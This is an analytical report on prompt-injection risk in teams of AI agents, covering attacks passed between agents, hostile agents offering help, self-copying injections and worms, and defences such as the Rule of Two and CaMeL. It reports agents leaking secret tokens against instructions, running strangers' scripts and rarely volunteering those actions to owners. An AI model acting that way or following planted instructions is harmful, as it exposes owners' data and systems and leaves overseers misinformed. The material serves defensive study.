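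| Model used for all the agents | Attacker knows the layout | Attacker doesn't know the layout |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4 to 6 | 7 to 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9 to 17 | 14 to 20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17 to 23 | 34 to 56 |
| o4-mini | 500 with the smallest database, otherwise no leaks | No leaks |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No leaks | No leaks |

These rates come from 2025 models, so they are weak evidence about current ones, but comparing them is still useful. Larger databases gave no consistent protection, and hiding the layout helped only a little with the weaker models. The attacks also disrupted the agents' ordinary work. GPT-4.1 answered at least 92% of the questions correctly without an attack, but only 62% to 78% during one. A user might have noticed a bad answer, but it would not have revealed that an email had been sent.

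For someone designing a swarm, the most useful result is that the attack's success depended on which model had which role. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the orchestrator and GPT-4.1 mini in the other roles, the attack needed 6 to 16 questions per leak. With the roles reversed, it needed at least 84 and failed completely in four of the six conditions. In the first arrangement, GPT-4.1 mini paraphrased the planted text in a way that hid its purpose, so Claude never saw the wording that it often recognised as suspicious elsewhere. Putting the best model in charge and using cheaper ones to read documents, as owners may be tempted to do, exposed the weaker model to the attacker's text in this test.

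Adding an orchestrator could make a system less secure. In a variant without the email agent, the attacker tried to get the private data copied into the public table. GPT-4.1 leaked data once in 167 to 250 questions when users talked directly to the database agent, and once in 42 to 63 when they went through an orchestrator. Claude Sonnet 4 never leaked data without an orchestrator, but with one it leaked once in 78 questions with the smallest database and about once in 500 with the largest. Gemini 2.5 Flash became slightly harder to attack with an orchestrator, so the effect is not general. Still, a model's safety record as a single agent is a poor guide to its safety in a group.

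Naik and colleagues warn that even an attack that succeeds 1 time in 500 could leak data within five days at a company of 100 people. They seem to assume that each person asks one question a day and that every question could trigger the attack. But only questions from privileged users can expose the private table, and only if they lead the agent to the planted text. If ten of the 100 people were privileged, the same calculation would give 50 days, which is still a short time for an attack that requires no further work from the attacker.

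### How often injection between agents works

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, compared injections passed between agents with more familiar kinds of injection. They built a six-agent system for analysing financial documents, with an orchestrator and five specialists that retrieved documents, ran code, analysed data, checked compliance and wrote the output. All six had standing instructions to reject unauthorised requests. The attacker controlled some of the content the system processed, but not the agents.

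The researchers tested 14 methods of attack with 50 texts each, and revised texts that failed in early rounds. An attack succeeded if an agent did something outside its permitted role. Injections between agents succeeded in 31% of attempts. This is an average of four methods:

- **Poisoned responses (36%):** a hijacked agent puts instructions in the results it returns.
- **Imitated formatting (34%):** a message looks as if it came from the system itself.
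- **Overlong responses (28%):** a long message pushes the receiver's own instructions out of its context.
- **Altered delegation (26%):** an agent asks for help from another agent that should not be involved.

This 31% is separate from the study's overall success rate, which was 31.2% across all 14 methods. Injections in tool output worked more often, at 43%, although those tests used different agents and texts. So the study doesn't show that agents trust their teammates more than documents. The particular danger of messages between agents is that they bypass filters that inspect only what enters the system from outside.

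The 31% figure is a poor estimate for any real system. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all from 2024, and for each method Paul and Nandy reported the highest rate among the three, which inflates the figure. If all three models were equally vulnerable at 26%, the highest of three samples of 50 would average about 31% by chance.

The rate may also leave out a step the attacker has to complete. Paul and Nandy describe a poisoned response as coming from an already compromised agent. An attacker who starts with a document would first have to hijack the agent that retrieves it, which worked 48% of the time. The poisoned response would then have to get past the next agent, which worked 36% of the time. If the two steps are independent, both succeed about 17% of the time.

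Paul and Nandy then tested four defences, separately and together. Message signing adds a record of the agents that contributed to a message and a cryptographic signature that shows which agent sent it. Sanitisation checks the format and length of each message and uses a classifier to detect instructions. Tool restriction follows the principle of least privilege, giving each agent only the access it needs for its task. Anomaly detection flags unusual patterns of communication. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

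| Defence | User input | Tool output | Between agents | Aimed at the orchestrator's coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| With message signing | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| With sanitisation | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| With restricted tools | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| With anomaly detection | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

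Signing seems to have worked very well, but the reason is unclear. A signature can expose a message that falsely claims to come from the compliance agent, but not one that the real compliance agent sends after an attacker has hijacked it, because that agent still has its signing key. Signing should therefore do little against poisoned responses. The record of contributors might help if the receiving agent gave less weight to anything that came from outside, but Paul and Nandy did not test it separately. Their result may depend on how they inserted the test messages.

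A signature is useful only if something checks it. The agents in the Hugging Face incident began signing their messages after one of them accidentally posted under another's name. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) reports that 19 agents published keys and sent 429 signed messages that day, and that METR found one agent acting on a signature it had never checked. A program that rejects unsigned messages before the model sees them would be more reliable than an agent that has to remember to check.

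The result for sanitisation is also strange. The researchers put sanitisers at every boundary between agents and limited message length specifically to stop overlong responses, yet the success rate of attacks between agents stayed at 31%. The study doesn't explain why.

Paul and Nandy's headline figure, that 4.2% of attacks still succeeded with all four defences in place, is also inconsistent with the rates in the table, which average about 3.2% when weighted by the number of methods in each category. The difference hardly matters in practice, because they tested a fixed set of texts. They acknowledge that attackers who adapt to the defences might do better, and cite a review in which such attackers succeeded more than 85% of the time against leading defences.

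The defences added only 225 milliseconds to a job with 15 messages. False alarms could be a bigger problem, because the classifier wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless content. If that rate applies to each message independently, about 29% of 15-message jobs would have at least one false alarm, and an unattended system would need a way to continue without a person to clear it.

### Help from strangers' agents

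A hostile outside agent can offer something the owner's agent needs. The American company AE Studio tested this in an experiment that TechRadar's *I would imagine this being a problem not only for secret keys* described in November 2026. Nine coding agents had to repair a faulty pricing service. Each held a secret token and had explicit instructions not to share it. They could visit a forum where 24 other agents had the solution, but to join they had to post the token and run an unfamiliar setup script.

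In 181 trials with this swarm, agents posted the token 15% of the time and ran the script 24% of the time. On an ordinary forum, the rates were 2% and 0%. For an agent with broad permissions, running the script is more serious than posting the token, because it lets the script's author run code on the owner's machine.

The contrast with the ordinary forum is large, but its cause is less clear because TechRadar doesn't explain whether that forum also demanded the token and the script. If it didn't, the difference partly reflects the demand itself, not just 24 agents making it together. A single agent making the same offer would be a better comparison for measuring the group's influence.

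AE Studio also told some agents that this was their last attempt and that a different agent would replace them if they failed. Of these, 34% ran the script, compared with 19% of the others. The overall rate of 24% suggests that about a third of the 181 trials included the threat. With groups of that size, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in 40, so the threat probably had some effect, but the size of that effect is uncertain. An attacker may not need to make such a threat, because owners sometimes write urgent instructions themselves, and repeated failures in an agent's context already give it a reason to accept help.

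The models differed sharply. GPT-6.1-Sol refused every request in 50 trials, though its true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%. DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3 accounted for much of the leaked material. Diogo de Lucena, AE Studio's chief scientist, regards this as a problem with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and worries that startups choose them because they are cheap. Price alone is a weak explanation, since the models' behaviour differed much more than their prices. GLM-5.3 costs $1.40 per million input tokens and GPT-6.1-Sol costs $2. The models also differ in training and general ability, and the experiment can't separate these causes.

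The 15% and 24% figures depend on which models AE Studio included and how often it ran each one, because the results vary so much between models. The result for an owner's own model matters more to them than either figure.

The press reports also contain counts that don't match the percentages. Fifteen per cent of 181 is about 27 leaks, and 24% is about 43 script executions. TechRadar instead reports that 43 agents leaked the token and 117 ran the script, and 117 would be 65% of the trials. A post quoted in ETV Bharat's *AI Agents Security Risk* (2026) describes another 49 runs, in which three agents posted the token and five ran the script, but adding these still leaves a large gap. The higher counts probably include other runs that the press didn't describe. The percentages are the better figures for the swarm trials, and the counts are useful mainly for showing what agents told their users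 afterwards.

Only 8 of the 43 agents that gave up the token mentioned it without being asked, and agents volunteered only 15 of the 117 script executions. When the researchers asked directly, agents admitted all 43 leaks and 109 of the executions. The agents rarely lied about what they had done, but an owner who read only the final report would usually have missed the leak or the script execution. An owner could ask every agent at the end of its run whether it had shared credentials or run outside code. This would take little effort and, on these figures, be surprisingly effective, but the answer would come too late to prevent the loss, and a hijacked agent might have instructions to deny what it had done.

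The additional 49 runs tested what happens when only leftover notes remain. According to the ETV Bharat post, 80% of the agents opened the forum and 59% signed up, but only about 6% posted the token and 10% ran the script. An attacker could therefore attract many agents without keeping other agents active, but seems to gain more from agents that respond.

Agents may also become less cautious during longer contact with other agents. In *Got a Secret?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa (2026) simulated a month on a social network with thousands of agents and found more privacy violations in multi-turn conversations than in single exchanges. This is another reason not to rely on tests that send an agent only one suspicious request.

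### Injections that copy themselves

An outside agent has to approach its targets one at a time or wait for them to visit. A self-replicating injection removes that limit, because every agent it hijacks can pass it on.

In 2024, Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi demonstrated an attack that spreads between AI email assistants. They called it Morris II, after a worm that spread across the early internet in 1988. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another. Morris II was text in an email. An AI assistant stored the email, retrieved it later while drafting a reply, and copied the text into that reply. The recipient's assistant then stored the reply and could repeat the process. The researchers tested Morris II on assistants they had built themselves.

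Later that year, Donghyun Lee and Mo Tiwari extended the idea to groups of cooperating agents in *Prompt Infection*. Their injections spread from agent to agent through ordinary messages. Naik and colleagues note that these groups had no central orchestrator, but think a similar infection could plausibly work in systems that have one. The OMNI-LEAK attack follows a fixed route and stops once the email is sent, without replicating.

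Whether a self-replicating injection spreads or dies out depends on how many new hijackings each hijacked agent causes on average. Epidemiologists use the same quantity, *R*, for diseases:

*R* = agents reached × chance the injection is copied × chance a reader obeys

Consider a hijacked agent that can post to a board read by 20 others. If there is a 50% chance that it copies the injection and a 5% chance that each reader obeys it, then

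*R* = 20 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.5.

Ten hijacked agents would lead to about five more, and those to two or three. Starting from one agent, the injection would hijack two in total, on average, including the first. If 60 agents read the board instead,

*R* = 60 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 1.5.

Now ten hijacked agents lead to 15 more, and those to 22 or 23. A single hijacking leads to an average of 58 new ones in the tenth round alone, provided there are still enough agents that haven't read the text. The two cases use the same model and injection and differ only in the number of readers, so an owner could turn a contained problem into a growing one just by adding agents to a shared channel.

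An *R* above 1 doesn't guarantee an outbreak. In the example with 60 readers, half of all hijacked agents never copy the injection, and sometimes none of the agents that read a copy obey it. An injection that starts with one agent therefore has about a 70% chance of dying out by itself. An attacker can try again, and an owner who has seen several attempts die out can't conclude that the next one will.

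An *R* below 1 is also less reassuring if all the agents run the same model, because a text that works on one may work on all of them. If the 5% average means that one text in 20 works on every reader, an attacker who finds that text by testing has an *R* of 20 × 0.5 × 1 = 10, even on the smaller board.

Measured success rates give a rough idea of how large a group an injection would need to keep spreading. Suppose half of all hijacked agents copied the injection. If 31% of readers obeyed it, the rate in Paul and Nandy's tests of injection between agents, seven readers would be enough to push *R* above 1. At the 0.2% single-attempt rate reported for Claude Opus 5, it would take more than 1,000. Neither rate comes from a self-replicating attack, which may succeed less often because it has to make the agent copy the text as well as do harm.

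Agents often summarise what they read, and a summary may drop an injection's instruction to pass the text on, which makes it harder for the injection to spread. But paraphrasing can also help an attack, as when GPT-4.1 mini hid the purpose of an injection from Claude. A self-replicating injection would spread best if summaries kept its copying instruction but dropped the suspicious wording. Attackers can spread an injection more easily through shared files and message boards, which keep the original text for every later reader.

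### Worms made of ordinary code

Worms can also spread among agents' machines without manipulating the agents' models. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a prototype worm that carries its own AI agent. It breaks into a computer, runs there and uses that machine to attack others. Many of its attempts fail, but a growing number of copies keep attacking. The language model is the attacker's tool here, so the victims need not use AI agents, and training agents to resist injections would not slow the worm down.

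OX Security found an MCP registry entry that linked to material from the npm worm Shai-Hulud. The worm also spread through ordinary code, by stealing developers' publishing credentials and using them to release infected versions of their packages. An agent that installs an infected package exposes its owner to the same risk as installing it by hand would, but an unattended agent may install more packages with less thought.

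The two methods can also be combined. NVIDIA's malicious library wrote instructions for Codex into a project file. If those instructions had told Codex to copy the library into other projects, the attack would have needed both the code and a model that followed the instructions to keep spreading. The defence that can stop such a worm depends on how the worm makes its next copy. If installing a package or opening a folder is enough to make the copy, the owner has to block the code from running or limit the credentials it can steal. A more resistant model lowers *R* only when a model has to read the text and pass it on.

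## Defences, and what each can guarantee

A more resistant model and a narrower credential can both stop a worm, but they give the owner different kinds of assurance. An owner's expected loss from injections is roughly

encounters × chance of a hijacking × loss per hijacking.

Training and filters reduce the chance of a hijacking, but nobody can measure that chance for attacks that haven't been tried yet. Sandboxes, narrow credentials and spending limits reduce the loss if a hijacking succeeds. The owner can often work out the worst case in advance from the agent's permissions, because an agent without access to the payroll file, for example, can't leak it, whatever text it reads.

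### Making a hijacking less likely

Developers can train a model on attacks (as OpenAI did with GPT-Red), mark which text came from outside, or have a second model scan for injections. Measured attack success rates have fallen considerably, but attackers who adapt to the defence they face have defeated many published filters.

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, distrusts products that advertise catching 95% of attacks, because in web security 95% is "very much a failing grade". He is right about attackers who can retry, because even with only a 5% chance of getting past a filter on each attempt, they are likely to succeed soon.

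The verdict is too harsh for a filter that works alongside a resistant model. If the filter stops 95% of injections and the model follows 1% of those it reads, one injection in 2,000 succeeds, assuming that those that pass the filter are no more likely to work than the rest. That reduction is worth having, but the owner still doesn't know how much she could lose when an injection succeeds.

### The lethal trifecta

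Willison recommends looking at what an agent can do. His "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An attacker can get an agent with all three to send them private data. If any one is missing, this theft fails, because the agent has nothing to steal, never reads the attacker's instructions, or can't deliver the data.

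An email account can supply all three abilities, since it holds private messages, accepts text from strangers and sends mail. Willison lists examples from products including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Copilot, and notes that vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. Those fixes don't protect owners who assemble an agent from several MCP servers, because tools that are harmless separately can supply all three abilities together.

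The trifecta covers only data theft. An agent with no way to send anything out can still delete files or recommend a faulty software release.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea to other kinds of damage. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse injections, Meta advises, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
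- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

Meta's main example is an assistant that manages an inbox. Without A, it reads mail only from trusted senders, so it misses an enquiry from a new customer. Without B, it works in a test environment and can't handle the owner's real mail. With C restricted, it can send only to trusted recipients, or write drafts for a person to check. Drafts suit an agent that works overnight, because the owner can approve them in the morning.

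An agent can also exchange one property for another partway through a task. It might browse the web without access to private data, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens the company's files, so it can't send out any secrets it reads there. An injection from the browsing stage could still distort the report the agent writes.

If a task needs all three properties in one session, Meta says the agent should not run autonomously and needs human approval or another reliable check. Meta concedes this works poorly for background processes, where asking a person may be disruptive or ineffective. It hopes other agents might eventually do the checking.

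Deciding what counts as a sensitive system can also be hard. Cline's issue agent might have seemed to have only A and C, because it couldn't reach the publishing credentials, but it shared a cache with the job that held them. An owner who applies the rule therefore has to treat anything as sensitive if a later job will trust it.

### Why the rule fails for a team

Each of the three agents in the OMNI-LEAK experiment satisfied the Rule of Two when judged by its own tools alone. The database agent read a field that an attacker had written and could open a private table, which gave it properties A and B. The email agent could send messages, which gave it C, and the orchestrator had no outside tools. Together they had all three properties, which the attack needed.

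The same gap exists between sessions of a single agent. During a heartbeat, an OpenClaw agent might read a forum in a session with no private data and save a note. A later session might load that note while it has access to the owner's files and email. Neither session appears to break the rule if the designer forgets that the note came from a forum.

A stricter count would treat a message or note as untrustworthy if it drew on any untrustworthy text. OMNI-LEAK's email agent would then have all three properties, because it received a stranger's request and private data and could send both by email. The rule would require approval for its emails, which would remove much of the reason for automating them. To avoid that, a designer has to let the agent use outside data without letting that data determine what the agent does.

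### CaMeL on one small task

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a design called CaMeL for defending against prompt injection. It builds on Willison's earlier proposal for an assistant with two models, as he explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). A privileged model reads the owner's request and plans the tool calls without ever seeing outside text. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads that text instead.

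Suppose the owner asks the assistant to find Bob's address in her last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. The privileged model writes a short program before anything has opened the email:

1. Fetch the last email and store it as *email*.
2. Have the quarantined model find Bob's address in *email*, and store the answer as *address*.
3. Send the reminder to *address*.

A separate program, the interpreter, runs these steps and records where each value came from. It labels *email* as untrusted and gives *address* the same label because *address* was derived from *email*.

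If a stranger wrote that email and included an instruction to forward the whole inbox, the instruction would have no effect. The quarantined model can't forward anything, and the interpreter accepts only an email address from that model. The privileged model, which could have planned a forwarding step, never receives the instruction.

The stranger could instead try to make the quarantined model return the stranger's own address. The plan would stay the same, but Bob's reminder would go to the stranger. Willison's original design did not prevent this, and CaMeL's labels are meant to catch it. Before step 3, the interpreter applies a rule that email may go only to trusted recipients. If *address* is not on the owner's list, it prompts her to approve the message.

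An unattended agent has nobody to ask, so it must wait or give up. The owner also has to write these rules and keep them up to date. CaMeL's developers acknowledge this burden and the risk that people who get many requests will approve them by reflex.

### What CaMeL can't protect

CaMeL doesn't check whether a value is true. If the owner asks for a summary of the email, a stranger's lies can appear in the summary, and CaMeL will deliver it to any recipient the rules allow. The fixed plan also can't handle a request such as "do whatever Bob's email asks", because the steps are in text that the planner mustn't read. Many coding tasks have the same problem, since an agent often learns what to do next from an error message.

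Outside text can also influence which part of a plan runs. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering. A plan for using a website might include a step for closing a cookie notice if one appears. An attacker can then get the agent to click an advertisement by making it look like a cookie notice. This works even though the planner never reads the attacker's text, because the plan already includes the click.

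CaMeL's guarantee also depends on correct labels, and Garby, Gordon and Sands found a gap in them (*The LLMbda Calculus*, 2026). If a program changes a value only when a condition involving a secret is true, an unchanged value also reveals something about the secret. CaMeL doesn't label that unchanged value as untrusted.

### CaMeL agents in a team

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) shows that a team of agents can still be vulnerable when each agent uses CaMeL. The researchers built a team with a database agent, an orchestrator and a notification agent, all running GPT-5.2. The user asked the team to send Julie a summary of job applicants' details on Slack. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the details to an outside address.

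The database agent and the orchestrator followed the same plans as without the attack. But the orchestrator's request to the notification agent included the summary, which contained the planted instruction. The notification agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and planned two messages, one to Julie and one to the outsider.

Let *P*(*u*) be the plan that the privileged model writes for a user's instruction *u*. Outside data *d* can affect which branch of that plan runs but can't add a step to it. In a team, the second agent's plan is *P*(*m*), where *m* is the message from the first agent. If *m* contains *d*, the second plan depends on *d*, so an attacker who controls *d* can add a step to it.

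Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this applies beyond their example. In any orchestrated team of two or more agents with at least one untrusted source, some request will let outside text change a plan, provided that a user can ask each agent to pass the result of one tool to another. Many ordinary requests may still be safe.

Separate CaMeL agents block some attacks on teams. In OMNI-LEAK, the planted text had to make the database agent open a second table, which CaMeL's fixed plan doesn't allow. The attack failed in all five trials with CaMeL. Five trials are very few, so the fixed plan is better evidence that CaMeL blocks this attack than the trial results are.

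The researchers' repair, multi-CaMeL, splits every request between agents into an instruction, which the receiving planner reads, and a set of values, which it can't read. In the Slack example, the instruction would be to send the supplied content to the supplied recipient, and the summary would be passed as a value. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains tool output, so the sending agent can't mix the two parts by mistake.

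To test this, the researchers divided the tools in AgentDojo, a standard benchmark of ordinary tasks and planted attacks, among teams of agents. They ran 949 attacks per model in each arrangement.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
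| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Every attack that got past the separate CaMeL agents came through a message between them. The average of 12.9% comes almost entirely from two older models. Even without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack, but the researchers warn against assuming it is immune, because stronger attackers have succeeded against every leading model in large competitions.

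The guarantee covers teams in which each agent takes requests from only one other agent. Agents that share a message board or write to common files need a different arrangement, which Peters-Gill and colleagues leave to future work. Multi-CaMeL still allows branch steering and has the labelling gap that Garby and colleagues found.

### The cost in completed tasks

CaMeL's developers claimed that it "effectively solves" AgentDojo. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing defence, reports a rerun in which none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw completed 59, though a small share of attacks succeeded against it. The rerun may understate what a well-configured CaMeL can do, because a competitor ran it and had to adapt CaMeL's code. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL needs a description of each tool's output in advance,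 because its planner has to write code for results it will never see.

| Design | Test | Cost in completed work |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL (rerun in *SecureClaw*) | AgentDojo without attacks | 29 of 97 tasks done, against 59 with SecureClaw |
| CaMeL in each agent | Industrial maintenance tasks, five models | 21.6 percentage points fewer than without CaMeL |
| Multi-CaMeL | Same tasks, five models | 24.8 points fewer |
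| Multi-CaMeL | Same tasks, the two strongest models | About 14 points fewer |
| CaMeL-NOVA (Foerster and colleagues) | Computer use through a graphical interface | At best 57% of a frontier model's usual performance |

Most of the loss comes from planning too early. An ordinary agent that finds a file missing can look elsewhere, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its plan allowed for the problem. In some of the maintenance tasks, one agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby ones, and the next agent continued as normal. This is serious in unattended work because the result looks complete.

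Stronger models lose less completed work with CaMeL, probably because they plan ahead better, but they also resisted the test attacks better without it. The two strongest models completed about 14 points less work with CaMeL on one benchmark, while their attack success rate without it averaged under 1% on the other. An owner who trusted those attack rates might reasonably choose not to use CaMeL. It is most useful to an owner who doesn't trust them, or whose agent can do damage that she couldn't repair.

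Graphical interfaces are harder still, because the planner can't see the screen. CaMeL-NOVA, which Foerster and colleagues built for them, writes plans with an average of 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five and four in plans for AgentDojo tasks. Roughly half of each plan deals with situations that never arise. The researchers also report the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds, which overstates the performance of any agent that can't identify the successful attempt.

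Another successor aims to waste less work. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, consider an agent that investigates a security alert and then disconnects the affected computer, which requires approval from the incident team. CaMeL checks for approval only when the agent tries to disconnect the computer, perhaps after hours of analysis. CaMeLoT turns the plan into a map of every path it could take and checks a rule such as

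always (computer disconnected ⇒ approval given)

before the first tool runs. If one path breaks the rule, the planner gets that path back and tries to repair the plan.

CaMeLoT can also enforce a rule that every open incident ticket must eventually be closed. CaMeL can't easily do this because it checks calls as they happen, and the fault here is a call that never happens. However, CaMeLoT sometimes rejects safe plans because it assumes a loop might stop after any number of rounds. Rules that depend on actual values, such as a particular recipient, can still be checked only when the plan runs.

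### Limits around an ordinary agent

Most owners run agents that read and decide as they go, with no fixed plan. These owners can still limit what a hijacked agent could do.

| Control | Attack it stops | Attack it leaves | Work it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Reading or changing files elsewhere on the machine | Sabotage inside the project, or theft through a permitted tool | Jobs that need the rest of the machine |
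| List of approved sites | Sending data to an unapproved site | Sending data through an approved site | Open-ended web research |
| Short-lived, narrow credentials | Using a stolen key later or on another system | Misuse during the run, within the key's permissions | Long jobs, and jobs across several systems |
| Separate session for background reading | A false claim that stays in context until the owner asks a question | A false note in a file that both sessions read | Linking overnight reading to the owner's conversation |
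| Spending limit | A runaway bill or one large payment | Small payments, or using up the allowance to stop work | Legitimate jobs that turn out to be expensive |
| Approval for irreversible actions | A payment or deletion that a careful reader would refuse | Harmful steps that look reversible or routine | Anything that has to finish before a person is free |

#### Sandboxes and network limits

A sandbox gives firm protection only against actions it covers. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes a sandbox that permits email, where a prompt-injected agent can still send private data in a plausible message. In 2026, researchers found flaws in the sandboxes of several popular coding agents. In some cases the agent stayed inside the sandbox but wrote a file that a trusted program outside later acted on. Vendors have patched several of these flaws. As with Cline's shared cache, the owner has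 to protect everything that reads the agent's output as well as the agent itself.

Willison writes in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* that an agent's ability to send data out is the easiest part of the trifecta to remove without making the agent much less useful. He approves of OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached personal ChatGPT accounts in June 2026. It uses fixed rules to limit outgoing requests, so an attacker can't get data out by persuading a model to make an exception. OpenAI says injections can still affect the accuracy of an answer, and its security chief recommends the mode only for people at higher risk because it removes some functions.

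A list of approved sites can't prevent data theft if an attacker can receive data at even one of them. Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work, could contact only certain addresses by default, but one belonged to an Anthropic service where an attacker could also have an account. Researchers used that service to steal files. Google's coding tool Antigravity, by default, allowed a site where anyone can collect incoming data. Owners should therefore check whether a stranger could receive data at each approved site.

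#### Credentials

A short-lived credential would probably have prevented the unauthorised Cline release, but it doesn't stop an attacker who uses the credential immediately, as happened at TanStack. Narrow permissions matter more against a hijacked agent, because it acts while its credentials are still valid.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) adds that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing what it is authorised to do there. A token that can read every customer's file doesn't show which customer the agent is working for, so the system has to check that separately. For coding agents, Willison recommends credentials for test accounts with strict spending limits, so that a thief gains little. This works for writing and testing software but not for repairing a live service.

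#### Separate sessions and spending limits

A separate session for background reading needs separate memory, or labels that survive when the agent rewrites a note. There is little evidence on how well either approach works. Chu reviewed 116 papers published up to April 2026 and found no benchmark that tested attacks that persist across sessions. MemPoison has since begun to fill this gap for memory.

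Spending limits need to account for the size of a swarm. An agent with a limit of $10 a day can pay three of the $3 licence fees that Zscaler found on a fake documentation site. If 200 agents each have that limit, the owner could lose $1,800 in a day without any agent exceeding it. A shared limit would cap the loss, but one attack could use it up and stop every agent. For payments, an owner can avoid both problems by allowing agents to pay only known recipients.

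#### Approval for irreversible actions

Suppose an agent has 400 actions to take overnight, and five of them are irreversible, such as sending a contract or deleting data that has no backup. If the agent saves those five for the morning, its owner can review each one properly, and only those five are delayed.

Asking for approval less often isn't enough to make people careful, though, since Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session. A useful request would also show what the action would do and where its details came from, for example that a payment would go to an account first mentioned in an email last night. CaMeL's labels could supply that information, whereas an ordinary agent may be wrong about its sources.

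Designers can also make more actions reversible. Backups and a delay before sending email let the owner return and undo some mistakes that would otherwise be permanent. Nothing can recall stolen data, so approval has to come before the data leaves.

### Should agents with broad access run unattended?

Anthropic's staff are the most confident in auto mode. Willison reports that Anthropic's Cat Wu told him almost everyone at the company uses it and that it had "pretty much mitigated every attack". Her colleague Thariq Shihipar later joked that the company should have titled its results "defeating the lethal trifecta". Their best evidence is the Trajectory Labs test, in which no attack succeeded against Claude in auto mode.

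Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval requests but doubts that it has solved the problem. He describes a software package whose documentation tells developers to fetch test files with a second program, which is malicious. He doesn't see how any version of auto mode could recognise this, because the request looks like a normal part of the work. Hall and Engelbrecht's attack on Claude Code worked in much the same way. Willison looks instead for ways to run agents without access to anything that could cause serious harm.

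The test results don't settle the matter. The tests found no failures in 72 scenarios, but even if those were a random sample, about 4% of such scenarios could still be vulnerable. Willison's example shows that an attack can succeed, but it doesn't show that successful attacks are common.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre is closer to Willison and questions whether a language model should be used at all where the remaining risk is intolerable. Researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere take a similar position on agent design. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes their view that safer agents should be unable to solve arbitrary tasks.

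Much of the disagreement is about how large a loss the owner could survive. Anthropic's measured rates are more than good enough when the worst outcome is a wasted afternoon on a test account. But a low rate in 72 scenarios is poor reassurance to an owner who could lose every customer's records, and who needs a limit that holds even when the model fails. On present evidence, it is hard to justify giving an agent broad access without review when the possible loss is that large, particularly since the owner can often narrow the agent's job.

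Paying invoices is one of the hardest cases, because the agent has to both read strangers' documents and move money. A quarantined model could extract the amount and account number, and a fixed plan could limit payments to accounts already on the company's supplier list and cap the daily total. Payments to new accounts would wait for a person, who would confirm the details by calling a number the company already had. A supplier on the list could still overcharge within the limit, but that risk existed before the company used an agent.
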